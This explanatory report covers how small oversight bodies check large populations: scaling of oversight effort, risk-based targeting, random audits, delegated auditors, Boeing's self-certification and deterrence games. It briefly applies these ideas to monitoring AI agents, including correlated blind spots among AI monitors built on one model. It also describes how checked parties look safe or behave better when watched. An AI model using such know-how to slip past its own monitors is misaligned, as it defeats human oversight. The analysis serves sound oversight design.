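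Reddit is a website divided into discussion groups, where volunteer moderators remove comments that break the rules. *Bottom-up Systems at Scale* (Bhattacharya, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) studied groups ranging from ten members to over ten million. Removals scaled with the number of active users to the power of 1.18, so moderators in larger groups removed more comments per active user.

But users in larger groups also wrote more. The number of comments grew with an exponent of 1.12 against group size, so removals grew with an exponent of only about 1.05 against comments. Much of the apparent rise in the enforcement burden therefore comes from people writing more. Removals are also an imperfect measure of human effort, since bots can remove comments too.

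Reddit's moderators use bots to post reminders and warnings. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the number of bot comments grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, with an exponent of 0.95, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. They found no sign that the bots offset the growing load on human moderators.

### What happens when size grows a thousandfold

Small differences between exponents lead to large differences in oversight effort when size changes a great deal. This table shows how that effort would change if each pattern held while the work overseen grew a thousandfold.

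| Exponent | Where it comes from | Growth in effort | New oversight ratio, compared with the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Audit fees | 32-fold | 3% |
| 0.62 | Federal Reserve hours, March 2016 slides | 72-fold | 7% |
| 0.91 | Managers in Norwegian companies | 537-fold | 54% |
| 0.96 | Federal Reserve hours, April 2016 working paper | 759-fold | 76% |
| 1.28 | Lawyers in US cities | 6,900-fold | 690% |

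A team of ten would become about 720 people at an exponent of 0.62, 5,370 at 0.91 and 69,000 at 1.28. Even at the lowest exponent in the table, it would exceed 300.

The two Federal Reserve figures come from the same economists, studying the same supervisors, in consecutive months, yet their implied estimates for a thousandfold increase in size differ more than tenfold. Statistical error adds to the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for Norwegian companies runs from 0.88 to 0.93, which allows for anything between 437-fold and 617-fold growth for the same increase. These exponents are too uncertain to establish how many overseers a much larger system would need.

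An exponent above 1 also cannot hold indefinitely, because the overseers would eventually outnumber everyone else. If they started as 10% of an organisation and their number grew with an exponent of 1.28, they would make up the whole organisation once it had grown about 3,700-fold. Well before then, the organisation would have to split up, automate some of the checking or tolerate more violations.

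### Whether the effort is enough

An exponent describes the oversight an organisation gets, which may be less than it needs. If a legislature freezes an inspectorate's budget while the industry it inspects doubles in size, the measured exponent is 0, even if the inspectors now miss more violations. The size of the IAEA's inspectorate likewise depends on both how much nuclear material there is to check and how much member states are willing to pay.

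Eisenbach and colleagues' results suggest that the Federal Reserve supervised banks too little. They estimated that if it had entered 2007 with the staff it had in 2014, bank distress would have been about 10% lower during the crisis and its aftermath. They also roughly estimated that raising the supervision budgets of the Federal Reserve and two other agencies by 1% in 2017 would have cost about $47 million and reduced the expected costs of bank failures by about $270 million.

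On Wikipedia, disputes grow faster than oversight. Yoon and colleagues measured conflict by reverts, in which one contributor undoes another's edit. Reverts scaled with the number of contributors to an article with an exponent of 1.3, and administrators' activity with an exponent of 0.9. An article with a thousand times as many contributors would therefore have about 16 times as many reverts per administrator action. If these trends continued, reverts would equal edits at about 640,000 contributors, and the article would stop making progress.

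Reverts are a sign of trouble, but a contributor who reverts vandalism is also doing some of the overseer's work. The low exponent for administrators therefore leaves out much of the checking on Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues point out that counts of managers similarly omit the time other employees spend complying with rules and procedures, which may be why large organisations feel more bureaucratic even though they have fewer managers per employee.

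The relationship can also change over time. Comparing large and small universities in the same year does not show what happens as universities grow, and Yang and colleagues note that administrative costs at universities have risen over the years. In the formula, the constant *c* can rise while the exponent *b* stays the same. New laws, a scandal or a financial crisis can increase the oversight that an organisation of a given size receives.

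The oversight a growing system needs depends on whether it grows through larger units or more of them. If the hours needed to supervise a bank grow with its size to the power of 0.6, a bank a thousand times larger needs about 63 times the hours. But a thousand separate banks of the original size need a thousand times the hours, unless supervisors give each one less attention. An AI population can grow either way, through more agents on one shared project or through more projects that are largely unrelated.

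## How do small bodies choose where to look?

Small oversight bodies usually go first to the cases where they expect a check to do the most good. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must choose carefully because it and its state partners can visit fewer than 1% of about 8 million workplaces, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Studies of factories and workplaces suggest that choosing sites well can double or triple what the same number of inspections achieves.

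### Ranking cases by what a check would prevent

Risk-based targeting starts with a score for each case:

score = likelihood of a violation × harm it would do × chance that a check prevents the harm

The overseer ranks the cases by score and works down the list until the budget runs out. If some checks cost more than others, it ranks the cases by score divided by cost.

Suppose an inspectorate has 1,000 workplaces to cover and can make only 50 visits. Each serious hazard causes five injuries unless an inspector gets it fixed. The workplaces with the worst records belong to owners who mostly ignore inspectors.

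| Safety record | Workplaces | Chance of a serious hazard | Chance that a visit fixes it | Injuries prevented per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 50 | 40% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Mixed | 150 | 20% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Good | 800 | 2% | 50% | 0.05 |

Fifty visits to randomly chosen workplaces would prevent 7.5 injuries on average. Fifty visits to the workplaces with the worst records would prevent 20, and fifty to those with mixed records would prevent 30. An inspectorate that considered only likelihood and harm would visit the workplaces with the worst records, and so prevent 10 fewer injuries than if it visited those with mixed records.

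Visits prevent fewer injuries further down the list. Inspecting all 1,000 workplaces would prevent 150 injuries, but the first 200 visits in order of score would prevent 110 of them. A small inspectorate can therefore achieve a lot if a few cases carry most of the risk and it knows which ones they are. If every workplace had the same score, ranking them would work no better than choosing at random.

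### Patrols and alarms

An overseer can search for violations itself or rely on reports from the people affected. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) called these approaches police patrols and fire alarms in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, their paper on how the US Congress oversees government agencies. Patrols include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). Congress sets up alarms by giving citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agencies on its behalf. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that a Congress that seldom patrols is not necessarily neglecting its duty, because alarms can provide oversight with fewer resources.

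Alarms have an advantage when the population grows, since more workplaces also mean more workers who can complain. But somebody still has to answer the complaints, and alarms fail when victims don't notice the harm or are afraid to report it. A worker can see that a machine has no guard, but may not know that a solvent will cause cancer in twenty years. The theft of nuclear fuel may have no victims until someone builds a weapon.

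Most overseers both patrol on their own initiative and respond to complaints. OSHA inspects workplaces from a list of dangerous sites, and many of its unscheduled inspections begin with an employee's complaint, according to *Are You on OSHA's Hit List*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN.

### Banks that rank high in their district

Because supervisors spend more time on troubled banks, a simple comparison cannot show whether extra attention helps.

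*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's district boundaries to get around this problem. The twelve districts have kept the same boundaries for a century, while the banks have changed greatly. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank can therefore be among the largest in its district even though a bank of the same size would rank much lower in another.

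Supervisors in each district concentrate on their own largest banks. In one study, banks that were among the five largest in their district, or close in size to the fifth, received about twice as many supervisory hours as similar banks that ranked lower in other districts.

The economists then compared 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks, from 1991 to 2014, with two matches each from other districts. The matches were similar in size, complexity, lending and market share, but their average rank was 10.6, against 4.3 for the top-ranked banks. The top-ranked banks had about 25% fewer bad loans as a share of lending, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. There was stronger evidence that their earnings fluctuated less, by about 40%. They were no less profitable and grew no more slowly, and the differences in risk were largest in downturns.

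Because this was not an experiment, Hirtle and colleagues could not rule out other differences between the groups, such as weaker competition for the leading banks in a district. They also had to leave out the very largest banks because these had no match. If the extra hours explain the results, which banks become safer depends partly on the old district boundaries. The study does not show whether the same hours would have done more good elsewhere, a question that also remains open for the shift of hours towards large banks after 2008.

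### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment tested what happens when inspectors cannot choose where to go. The regulator had too few inspectors to visit every plant as often as the rules required.

The sample was 960 highly polluting plants, according to a project summary with the same title from J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments. The researchers randomly chose 481 plants for extra inspections and left the other 479 under the usual regime. Each chosen plant was due one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. The regulator could not direct the extra visits to plants it suspected.

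Inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose itself. In an earlier working paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much, in penalties and other regulatory burdens, in the group with extra visits as in the comparison group.

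The researchers then used the experiment to model how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. In the model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Inspections the regulator targets reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from simulations, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct finding that the extra visits achieved little.

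Inspectors who are free to choose where to look may spare a friend or favour an easy visit. Duflo and colleagues found that in Gujarat it was still better to let them choose, because they knew the plants. But the regulator had poor information about pollution, so it chose much less well than it could have with better monitoring.

### Choosing workplaces to inspect

OSHA's main targeting programme included a lottery, which let researchers measure the effect of inspections and where that effect is largest. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses the programme's lists for 2001 to 2010.

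Each year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. It put roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. If a local office could not visit every site on its list, it entered the number it could visit, and software picked that many at random. Researchers could therefore compare 6,977 cases where a site was picked to 9,164 where it was not.

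Over the next five years, sites that the lottery picked had about 4% fewer serious injuries, meaning those that kept someone off work. The statistical margin runs from almost no effect to about 7%. OSHA never inspected some of these sites, and it later inspected some that the lottery had not picked. After allowing for this, Johnson and colleagues estimated that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 per site. They valued the benefit at about $125,000, roughly 35 times what the inspection cost OSHA.

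They then asked how many injuries OSHA could have averted with the same number of inspections at different sites. One machine-learning model predicted how many injuries each site would have without an inspection. Another estimated how much an inspection would reduce them, by learning from the lottery which kinds of site had improved most. The researchers trained the models on half the lottery sites, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

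| Sites OSHA would inspect first | Injuries averted, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the past four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest reduction predicted from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) reports that the best rule would have prevented up to 16,000 more injuries over the decade, a benefit worth nearly $1 billion.

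Most of the gain comes from the simplest rule, which uses four years of injury records. The actual programme used injury rates from a single year, two years earlier. Conversable Economist points out that four bad years suggest a lasting problem more strongly than one, which may be bad luck. OSHA could explain the four-year rule to any employer, which is harder with a machine-learning model. The models also predicted the number of injuries rather than the rate per worker, which favours larger sites, where one visit can protect more people.

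The estimates assume that sites OSHA doesn't visit would behave the same under a new rule. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing sites just above and just below the list cutoffs. OSHA was about 30 percentage points more likely to inspect a site just above a cutoff than one just below it. Yet among sites that OSHA did not pick, injuries were no lower above the cutoff than below it. OSHA didn't tell sites they were on a list, so they may not have known their risk of a visit had changed.

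### Where risk scores go wrong

Much of the information in a risk score comes from earlier checks, so the score can repeat earlier mistakes about where to look. Suppose 10% of factories break the rules in both the north and the south of a country. Last year inspectors made 90 visits in the north and 10 in the south, and found nine violations in the north and one in the south. If they divide this year's 100 visits in proportion to those violations, they will again make 90 in the north, and the imbalance can continue indefinitely. Comparing violations per visit would show that the two regions have the same rate, but inspectors cannot calculate a rate for places nobody has visited.

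The rules for which sites go on an inspection list can also leave out dangerous ones. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2012) found that 26% of worksites with reported severe injuries and illnesses fell outside the scope of OSHA's targeting programme because of their size, location or industry, so a better ranking of the listed sites would not have sent inspectors to them. Inspectors failed to reach 84% of the sites that the programme did target, partly because local offices had other priorities.

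The second weakness is that people can learn to look safe. An employer can lower a score based on its own reports by hiding injuries instead of preventing them. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a University of Pennsylvania researcher warned that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many firms that comply fully and misses others whose records are inaccurate.

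Johnson and colleagues checked whether employers had understated their injury rates to stay off the lists, which would have left an unusual number of sites just below the cutoffs. They found no such cluster. The cutoffs usually changed from year to year and applied to injuries from two years before, so employers would have struggled to aim for them. OSHA also audited a random sample of the reports and imposed large fines for inaccurate ones. A fixed, published cutoff with no audits would be much easier to exploit.

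A third problem is that an overseer who estimates likelihood from past cases will give a disaster that has never happened a likelihood of zero, and so a score of zero, however severe it would be. But if 1,000 random checks don't find the fault that would cause it, the overseer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.3% of sites have the fault. If the fault would injure 1,000 people, a rate of 0.3% means three expected injuries per site, more than the two expected at the worst workplaces in the earlier example. The fault could therefore rank last or first, depending on whether the overseer uses the observed rate or the highest rate the evidence allows.

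### Reserving some checks for random audits

Small oversight bodies usually choose most cases by risk score and the rest at random. The random audits show how often low-scoring cases involve violations, so the overseer can correct the scoring. They also mean that no one can be sure of escaping inspection.

The reserve has to cover the cases the score would leave out. OSHA's old lottery showed which dangerous sites improved after a visit, but little about sites with low reported injury rates, because most of them were not in the draw. The early-2000s plan that ISHN describes added 200 such sites at random to the primary list, about 5% of the list's usual size.

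Under its current rules, *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), OSHA chooses workplaces to inspect for their high or rising injury rates, and adds two random samples. It draws one from workplaces that report low injury rates, to check that their data are accurate, and the other from those that failed to report, so that employers cannot avoid inspection by withholding their figures.

Random audits cost something because they replace checks that would probably have done more good. If *r* is the share of checks the overseer reserves, and a targeted check does *k* times as much good as a random one, the loss is:

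share of benefit lost = r × (1 − 1/k)

In the example with 1,000 workplaces, *k* is 4, so reserving five of the 50 visits would reduce the injuries prevented from 30 to about 27.8, a loss of 7.5%. If *k* is 3, as in the Gujarat simulations, a 10% reserve reduces the benefit by about 7% and a 20% reserve by about 13%. The true loss is often smaller, because the overseer can drop the targeted checks with the lowest scores. At a *k* of 3, the overseer recovers the loss from a 10% reserve if the lessons from it make the remaining targeted checks about 7% more effective.

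A large overseer can reserve a smaller share of its checks for random selection than a small one can. About 60 random checks give a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of low-scoring cases, however many such cases there are. An inspectorate that makes only five random visits a year has a 23% chance of finding the fault in that year, and would need twelve years to make 60 visits, by which time the fault may have changed. An overseer that wants the same 95% chance in each of 20 industries needs 60 checks in each, or 1,200 in all.

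Random audits are poor at finding a single hidden danger, such as one low-scoring workplace that could cause a disaster. To find it, the inspectorate would have to work out how such a disaster could happen and then look for the conditions it requires, as the IAEA's analysts do when they map the ways a state could obtain weapons material.

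## Who does the checking that the small body cannot do?

People who work inside the overseen organisation, or are paid by it, do most of the checking. This delegated oversight lets a small body govern a very large organisation, but the total checking still grows roughly in proportion to the organisation's size. Delegation also creates a new problem, because the checkers may pass on wrong information or have reasons to keep quiet.

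### Layers of managers

Suppose a company has a million workers and each supervisor can look after ten people. The workers need 100,000 supervisors, who need 10,000 supervisors of their own, and so on up to a single supervisor at the top. That makes 111,111 supervisors in six layers.

The last two columns of this table show how much of what the top layer intends reaches the workers if each layer passes on 95% or 90% of what it receives.

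| Workers | Layers of supervisors | Supervisors | Supervisors per 100 workers | Share that arrives, at 95% per layer | Share that arrives, at 90% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 11 | 11 | 90% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 111 | 11.1 | 86% | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 111,111 | 11.1 | 74% | 53% |

Every company in the table has one person at the top, so the scaling exponent for the top is 0. But each has about 11 supervisors for every 100 workers, so the exponent for oversight as a whole is 1. The top can stay at one person only because the layers beneath it grow with the company. Real companies and agencies need slightly fewer managers than this as they grow, since the exponents Yang and colleagues measured were mostly a little below 1.

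The idea that losses between layers limit the size of companies comes from Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In an organisation with *n* levels, including the workers, the share that survives the whole journey is:

control = a^(n − 1)

Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) explains that Williamson expected some loss even when everyone shares the same goals, and more when they don't. Information also gets lost on its way up, so people at the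 top know less about each part of a larger company.

In Williamson's model, these losses eventually make growth unprofitable. If each supervisor has ten people and each layer preserves 95% of control, another layer multiplies the workforce by 10 but useful output by only 9.5. Suppose wages would take 70% of the company's income after materials without these losses. They take 95% with six layers and slightly more than 100% with seven layers and ten million workers, so the company then loses money.

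Giving each supervisor fewer people does not necessarily help. If each supervisor oversees five people, a million workers need about 250,000 supervisors in nine layers. With 95% control at each layer, only 63% of the top's intentions reach the workers. Closer supervision would have to raise control to about 96.6% per layer to get back to 74%.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, replied that the limit on a company's size depends on how supervisors watch people. The number of layers of management may limit size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but not if they can't. A worker who sees the supervisor coming can work hard just for the visit, while one who never knows has a reason to work steadily. The same applies to the supervisors, who have bosses of their own.

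Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size* (Camacho and White, 1981) refuted this reply mathematically. In any case, hidden monitoring mainly prevents slacking and does much less about an honest manager who misunderstands an instruction.

The practical limit on company size has also risen. In a summary of a 2002 doctoral thesis, Canbäck wrote that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. Walmart and Amazon now each employ more than a million people.

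The top can also bypass the layers of management by taking a random sample from the shop floor. This shows roughly how common violations are, however many managers stand in between. If the result differs sharply from what the managers report, the top knows that information is being lost or distorted on its way up.

### Nursing home chains

A company that runs a chain of nursing homes does some of the checking that the public regulator has no time to do. In *Too Big to Monitor?*, Tchuente (2025) asked whether this stops working once a chain gets too large. The study covers 601 American chains and counts the homes in each that are on a federal list of persistently poor performers.

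The number of failing homes in a chain rose slowly with the chain's size up to about 34 homes, and much faster above that. In the fitted model, doubling a chain from 10 homes to 20 adds 0.03 failing homes, while doubling it from 50 to 100 adds 0.38. Tchuente interprets the threshold as the size at which a head office can no longer keep up.

However, a bend can appear even if head offices do equally well at every size. If 0.5% of homes fail in every chain, going from 10 homes to 20 adds 0.05 failing homes and going from 50 to 100 adds 0.25, because the second step adds five times as many homes. The study relates the number of failing homes to the logarithm of chain size, and on that scale the number curves upwards even when the failure rate is constant. Comparing failures per home would be a better test.

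The other evidence on chains is mixed. Between inspections, homes in chains above the threshold worsened slightly relative to other homes, but the margin of error includes zero. Homes in large chains also had more similar ratings and violations to one another, so standard procedures may be helping. Homes did not join chains at random, so large chains may differ from small ones in ways unrelated to monitoring.

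### Auditors paid by the company they audit

Internal auditors are employees who check their own organisation's records and procedures. They usually report to the board as well as to managers, which makes it harder for a manager to hide a bad finding. In the US government, inspectors general do similar work with more independence. The inspector general's office for the US Department of Transportation, which has tens of thousands of employees, expects to have about 350 staff in the 2027 financial year.

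External auditors work for a separate firm, but the company they audit usually chooses and pays them, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. This arrangement is normal in finance, where the auditors of Enron and Wirecard approved accounts that hid large frauds. It is also common in food safety and environmental regulation.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, whose pollution regulator is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. The rules already limited how many plants a team could audit and how many years in a row it could return, and the regulator could ban auditors who cheated. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an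 audit, which in most cases was less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were probably making up their figures.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
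- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. By contrast, the extra inspections that researchers arranged in the same state had barely improved compliance.

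Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from hiring more honest people. Because the researchers introduced the four changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

A small overseer can check its auditors by repeating some of their readings. A team that audits 15 plants three times a year makes 45 visits, so repeating 20% of them takes nine return visits. If the team falsifies its readings on 29% of visits, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of the nine rechecks a falsified reading. Pollution varies from week to week, so a single mismatch proves little, but an auditor whose readings are consistently too low will stand out.

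### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Regulators can also delegate checks to a company's own staff. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, authorises a unit inside Boeing to approve some work on its behalf. The unit's employees know the aircraft much better than most outside inspectors could, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and careers.

The FAA has to approve the design of an aircraft and, separately, each aircraft that Boeing builds. The 737 MAX's fault was in its design. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people after new flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld the results of a simulator test in which a company pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software. It also found that some Boeing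 employees authorised to act for the FAA had failed to alert the agency to possible safety problems.

After the second crash, the FAA took over the final check on each new 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production faults. The check could not have revealed the 737 MAX's software problem, because the software was part of the approved design.

Boeing is again allowed to do the final check. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After comparing eight months of findings, the FAA (2026) concluded that the two were reaching similar results. Since 20 July 2026, Boeing has been able to certify every new 737 MAX and 787. The FAA expects this to free its inspectors to look for defects earlier in production.

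By alternating weeks with Boeing, the FAA could compare its own inspectors directly with Boeing's, which few overseers can do. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was comparing the results, and may have been more careful than they will be in future. Even if the two groups' findings are similar, both may be missing the same faults.

The FAA itself now does more of the checking of designs. The July decision applies only to individual aircraft, as Airways points out. When the agency approved the smaller 737 MAX-7 in August 2026, it said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other critical areas (FAA, 2026).

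Boeing's production remains a concern. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The FAA capped production at 38 of the aircraft a month and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to Funk's *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (2026). Workers had removed the panel for repairs and not secured it properly afterwards, and Boeing had no record of the removal. Accident investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight of such work, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

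Missing records are especially dangerous when a regulator relies on a company's own checks. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*).

The DOT Office of Inspector General oversees the FAA in turn. In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), its auditors concluded that those processes were not effective. They found, among other things, that FAA inspectors had not made sure that suppliers tested whether they could make parts to the required design. Focal News reports that the same office opened a wider audit in November 2026, covering the FAA's oversight of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The office's last audit of how the FAA oversees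 suppliers was in 2008.

### What a board can know

A company's board depends on managers, internal auditors and external auditors to check the company's work. Suppose ten directors each spend 250 hours a year on a company whose 100,000 employees each work 1,800 hours. The board then has one hour for every 72,000 hours its employees work. In that time directors can read summaries and question the people who wrote them, but they can inspect almost nothing themselves.

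Agreement between checkers should reassure a board only if they reached their conclusions separately. If three checkers work independently and each misses a certain problem 20% of the time, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if they rely on the same false records, they can all miss it. Directors can reduce this risk by meeting auditors without managers present and by giving employees a way to report problems directly to the board. The same risk arises when people delegate checking to several AI monitors built on one model.

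Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires directors to try in good faith to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. The rule comes from a 1996 court decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after investigations into illegal payments to doctors.

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Failing to detect a fraud does not by itself make them liable, and they may rely in good faith on what managers and outside experts tell them. The courts consider whether directors tried to stay informed, not whether the reports were accurate, so a board can meet the standard and still know very little.

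Shareholders rarely win such cases, but courts have taken them more seriously when a board ignored the company's most important risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had led to three deaths. Managers had received test results showing dangerous bacteria in the factories, but according to the shareholders, the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court held that neither amounted to a system for the board to monitor safety.

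Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument after the 737 MAX crashes. They alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million before trial. In 2023, a decision about McDonald's extended the duty to senior managers, who must report serious warning signs in their own areas to the chief executive or the board.

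## When does a small chance of being caught change behaviour?

A small chance of being caught deters people if the penalty is large enough to outweigh what they would gain. As a population grows, an overseer normally has to make more checks to keep that chance the same. A team of fixed size can sometimes avoid this by announcing whom it will punish first, but only if it can spot violations easily.

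### Weighing the gain against the penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who cares only about the money, and who minds a 10% risk of losing $1,000 no more than a certain loss of $100, will break a rule if:

gain > detection probability × penalty

Suppose an employee can pad an expense claim by $100, and the company fines anyone it catches $1,000. If the company detects 5% of padded claims, the expected penalty is $50, so padding is profitable on average. Padding loses money on average if the company detects more than 10%.

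Allingham and Sandmo applied the same reasoning to taxes in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). In their model, a taxpayer hides at least some income if the tax rate is higher than the detection probability times the penalty rate on hidden income. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, note that the US tax authority can audit fewer than 1% of returns a year, and that the penalty for negligent underreporting is 20% of the unpaid tax. Someone who underpays by $1,000 therefore owes $1,200 if caught, so underpaying is unprofitable only if the chance of being caught is above 83%. Most people pay much more tax than this calculation suggests, partly because employers report wages to the tax authority, which can then spot some underreporting without an audit.

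If every check on a padded claim exposes it, the company needs at least this many checks to deter padding:

checks = number of claims × gain / penalty

That is 100 checks for 1,000 claims and 100,000 checks for a million. The scaling exponent is 1.

The company could instead raise the penalty. With only 100 checks among a million claims, it would need a fine of $1 million to deter an employee from padding a claim by $100. In Becker's model, this deters padding just as well and avoids nearly all the checking. In practice, few employees could pay the fine, and a single mistaken accusation would ruin an innocent person. Chassang and colleagues add that the US constitution forbids excessive punishment.

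People also respond less to rare, severe penalties than the formula implies. Technion Canada's *On Violations, Enforcement, and Deterrence* describes experiments in which participants could lie for money. Frequent small fines reduced lying much more than occasional large ones.

Burglary also shows how a small chance of a severe penalty can fail to deter. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, estimated that American burglars in 2001 served an average of 36 days behind bars per burglary and gained less than $300 from it. Hardly anyone would commit a burglary for that amount if they were certain to serve 36 days. But each burglary actually carried roughly a one-in-twenty chance of about two years in prison, so a burglar could easily hope to avoid prison altogether.

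### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the chance of being caught as fixed, but inspectors may check less when there is little to find. Game theorists study this with the inspection game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does.

Suppose each check costs the inspector $50 of effort, and catching a padded claim earns the inspector a $250 reward. The employee can still gain $100 by padding a claim, at the risk of a $1,000 fine.

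| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee pads the claim** | Employee loses $900, inspector gains $200 | Employee gains $100, inspector gains nothing |
| **Employee is honest** | Employee gains nothing, inspector loses $50 | Neither gains anything |

No cell of the table is stable. If employees pad, the inspector wants to check. If the inspector checks, employees want to be honest, which makes checking a waste of effort. But once the inspector stops, employees want to pad again.

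The only balance is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably and neither can do better by changing how often it does what. If a share *x* of claims are padded, a check earns the inspector 250x − 50 on average. This is zero when *x* is 20%. If the inspector checks a share *y* of claims, padding earns an employee 100 − 1,000y, which is zero when *y* is 10%. In general:

violation rate = cost of a check / reward for catching a violation

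inspection rate = gain from a violation / penalty

The penalty appears only in the second formula. If the company doubles the fine to $2,000, the inspection rate halves to 5%, but the padding rate stays at 20%. Padding can't stay below 20%, because the inspector would then lose money on checks and do fewer of them until it paid employees to pad again. To reduce padding, the company has to change the inspector's incentives. If it halves the cost of a check, the padding rate falls to 10%.

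The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result famous. He used it to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a contest with another person as a problem one faces alone (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025, *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*). A driver who considers only the probability of being caught forgets that the police adjust to how drivers behave. Tsebelis concluded that the size of the punishment has no effect on how often people commit crimes.

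The main objection is that an overseer may be able to commit to an inspection rate in advance. If the company commits to checking 11% of claims, chosen at random, padding loses money on average and a calculating employee stops altogether. If the fine were doubled, checking 5.5% would be enough, so a higher penalty does reduce the checking needed without letting violations return. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers a harder case, in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover and the other side can count the visits. If the inspector can commit to a randomised plan, the other side still obeys the law as long as any inspections remain.

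Such a commitment is hard to keep because the better it works, the less the checks find. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, point out that most economic research since Becker has assumed that agencies can commit, although real agencies often have goals of their own and the public may not believe their announcements. They studied a regulator that cannot commit, wants convictions and pays an extra cost whenever it resumes inspecting after a break. A conviction shows firms that the regulator is active. Firms then offend less because they expect it to keep inspecting for a while to avoid paying the restart cost again. The effect fades if no further convictions follow.

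Ishikawa and Fontanari raise a different objection, based on simulations of limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. Crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles until, by chance, either crime or honesty dies out. High penalties make it more likely that crime dies out, so the penalty matters after all. But this effect vanishes when inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, as they are when a small body oversees a huge population. In the simulations, nobody reinvents a behaviour that has died out, which is a doubtful assumption for crime.

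### How one budget can produce two stable states

In the inspection game, inspectors can check as much as they like, but many real enforcers have a fixed capacity and use all of it. The risk to each violator then depends on how many others are breaking the rules.

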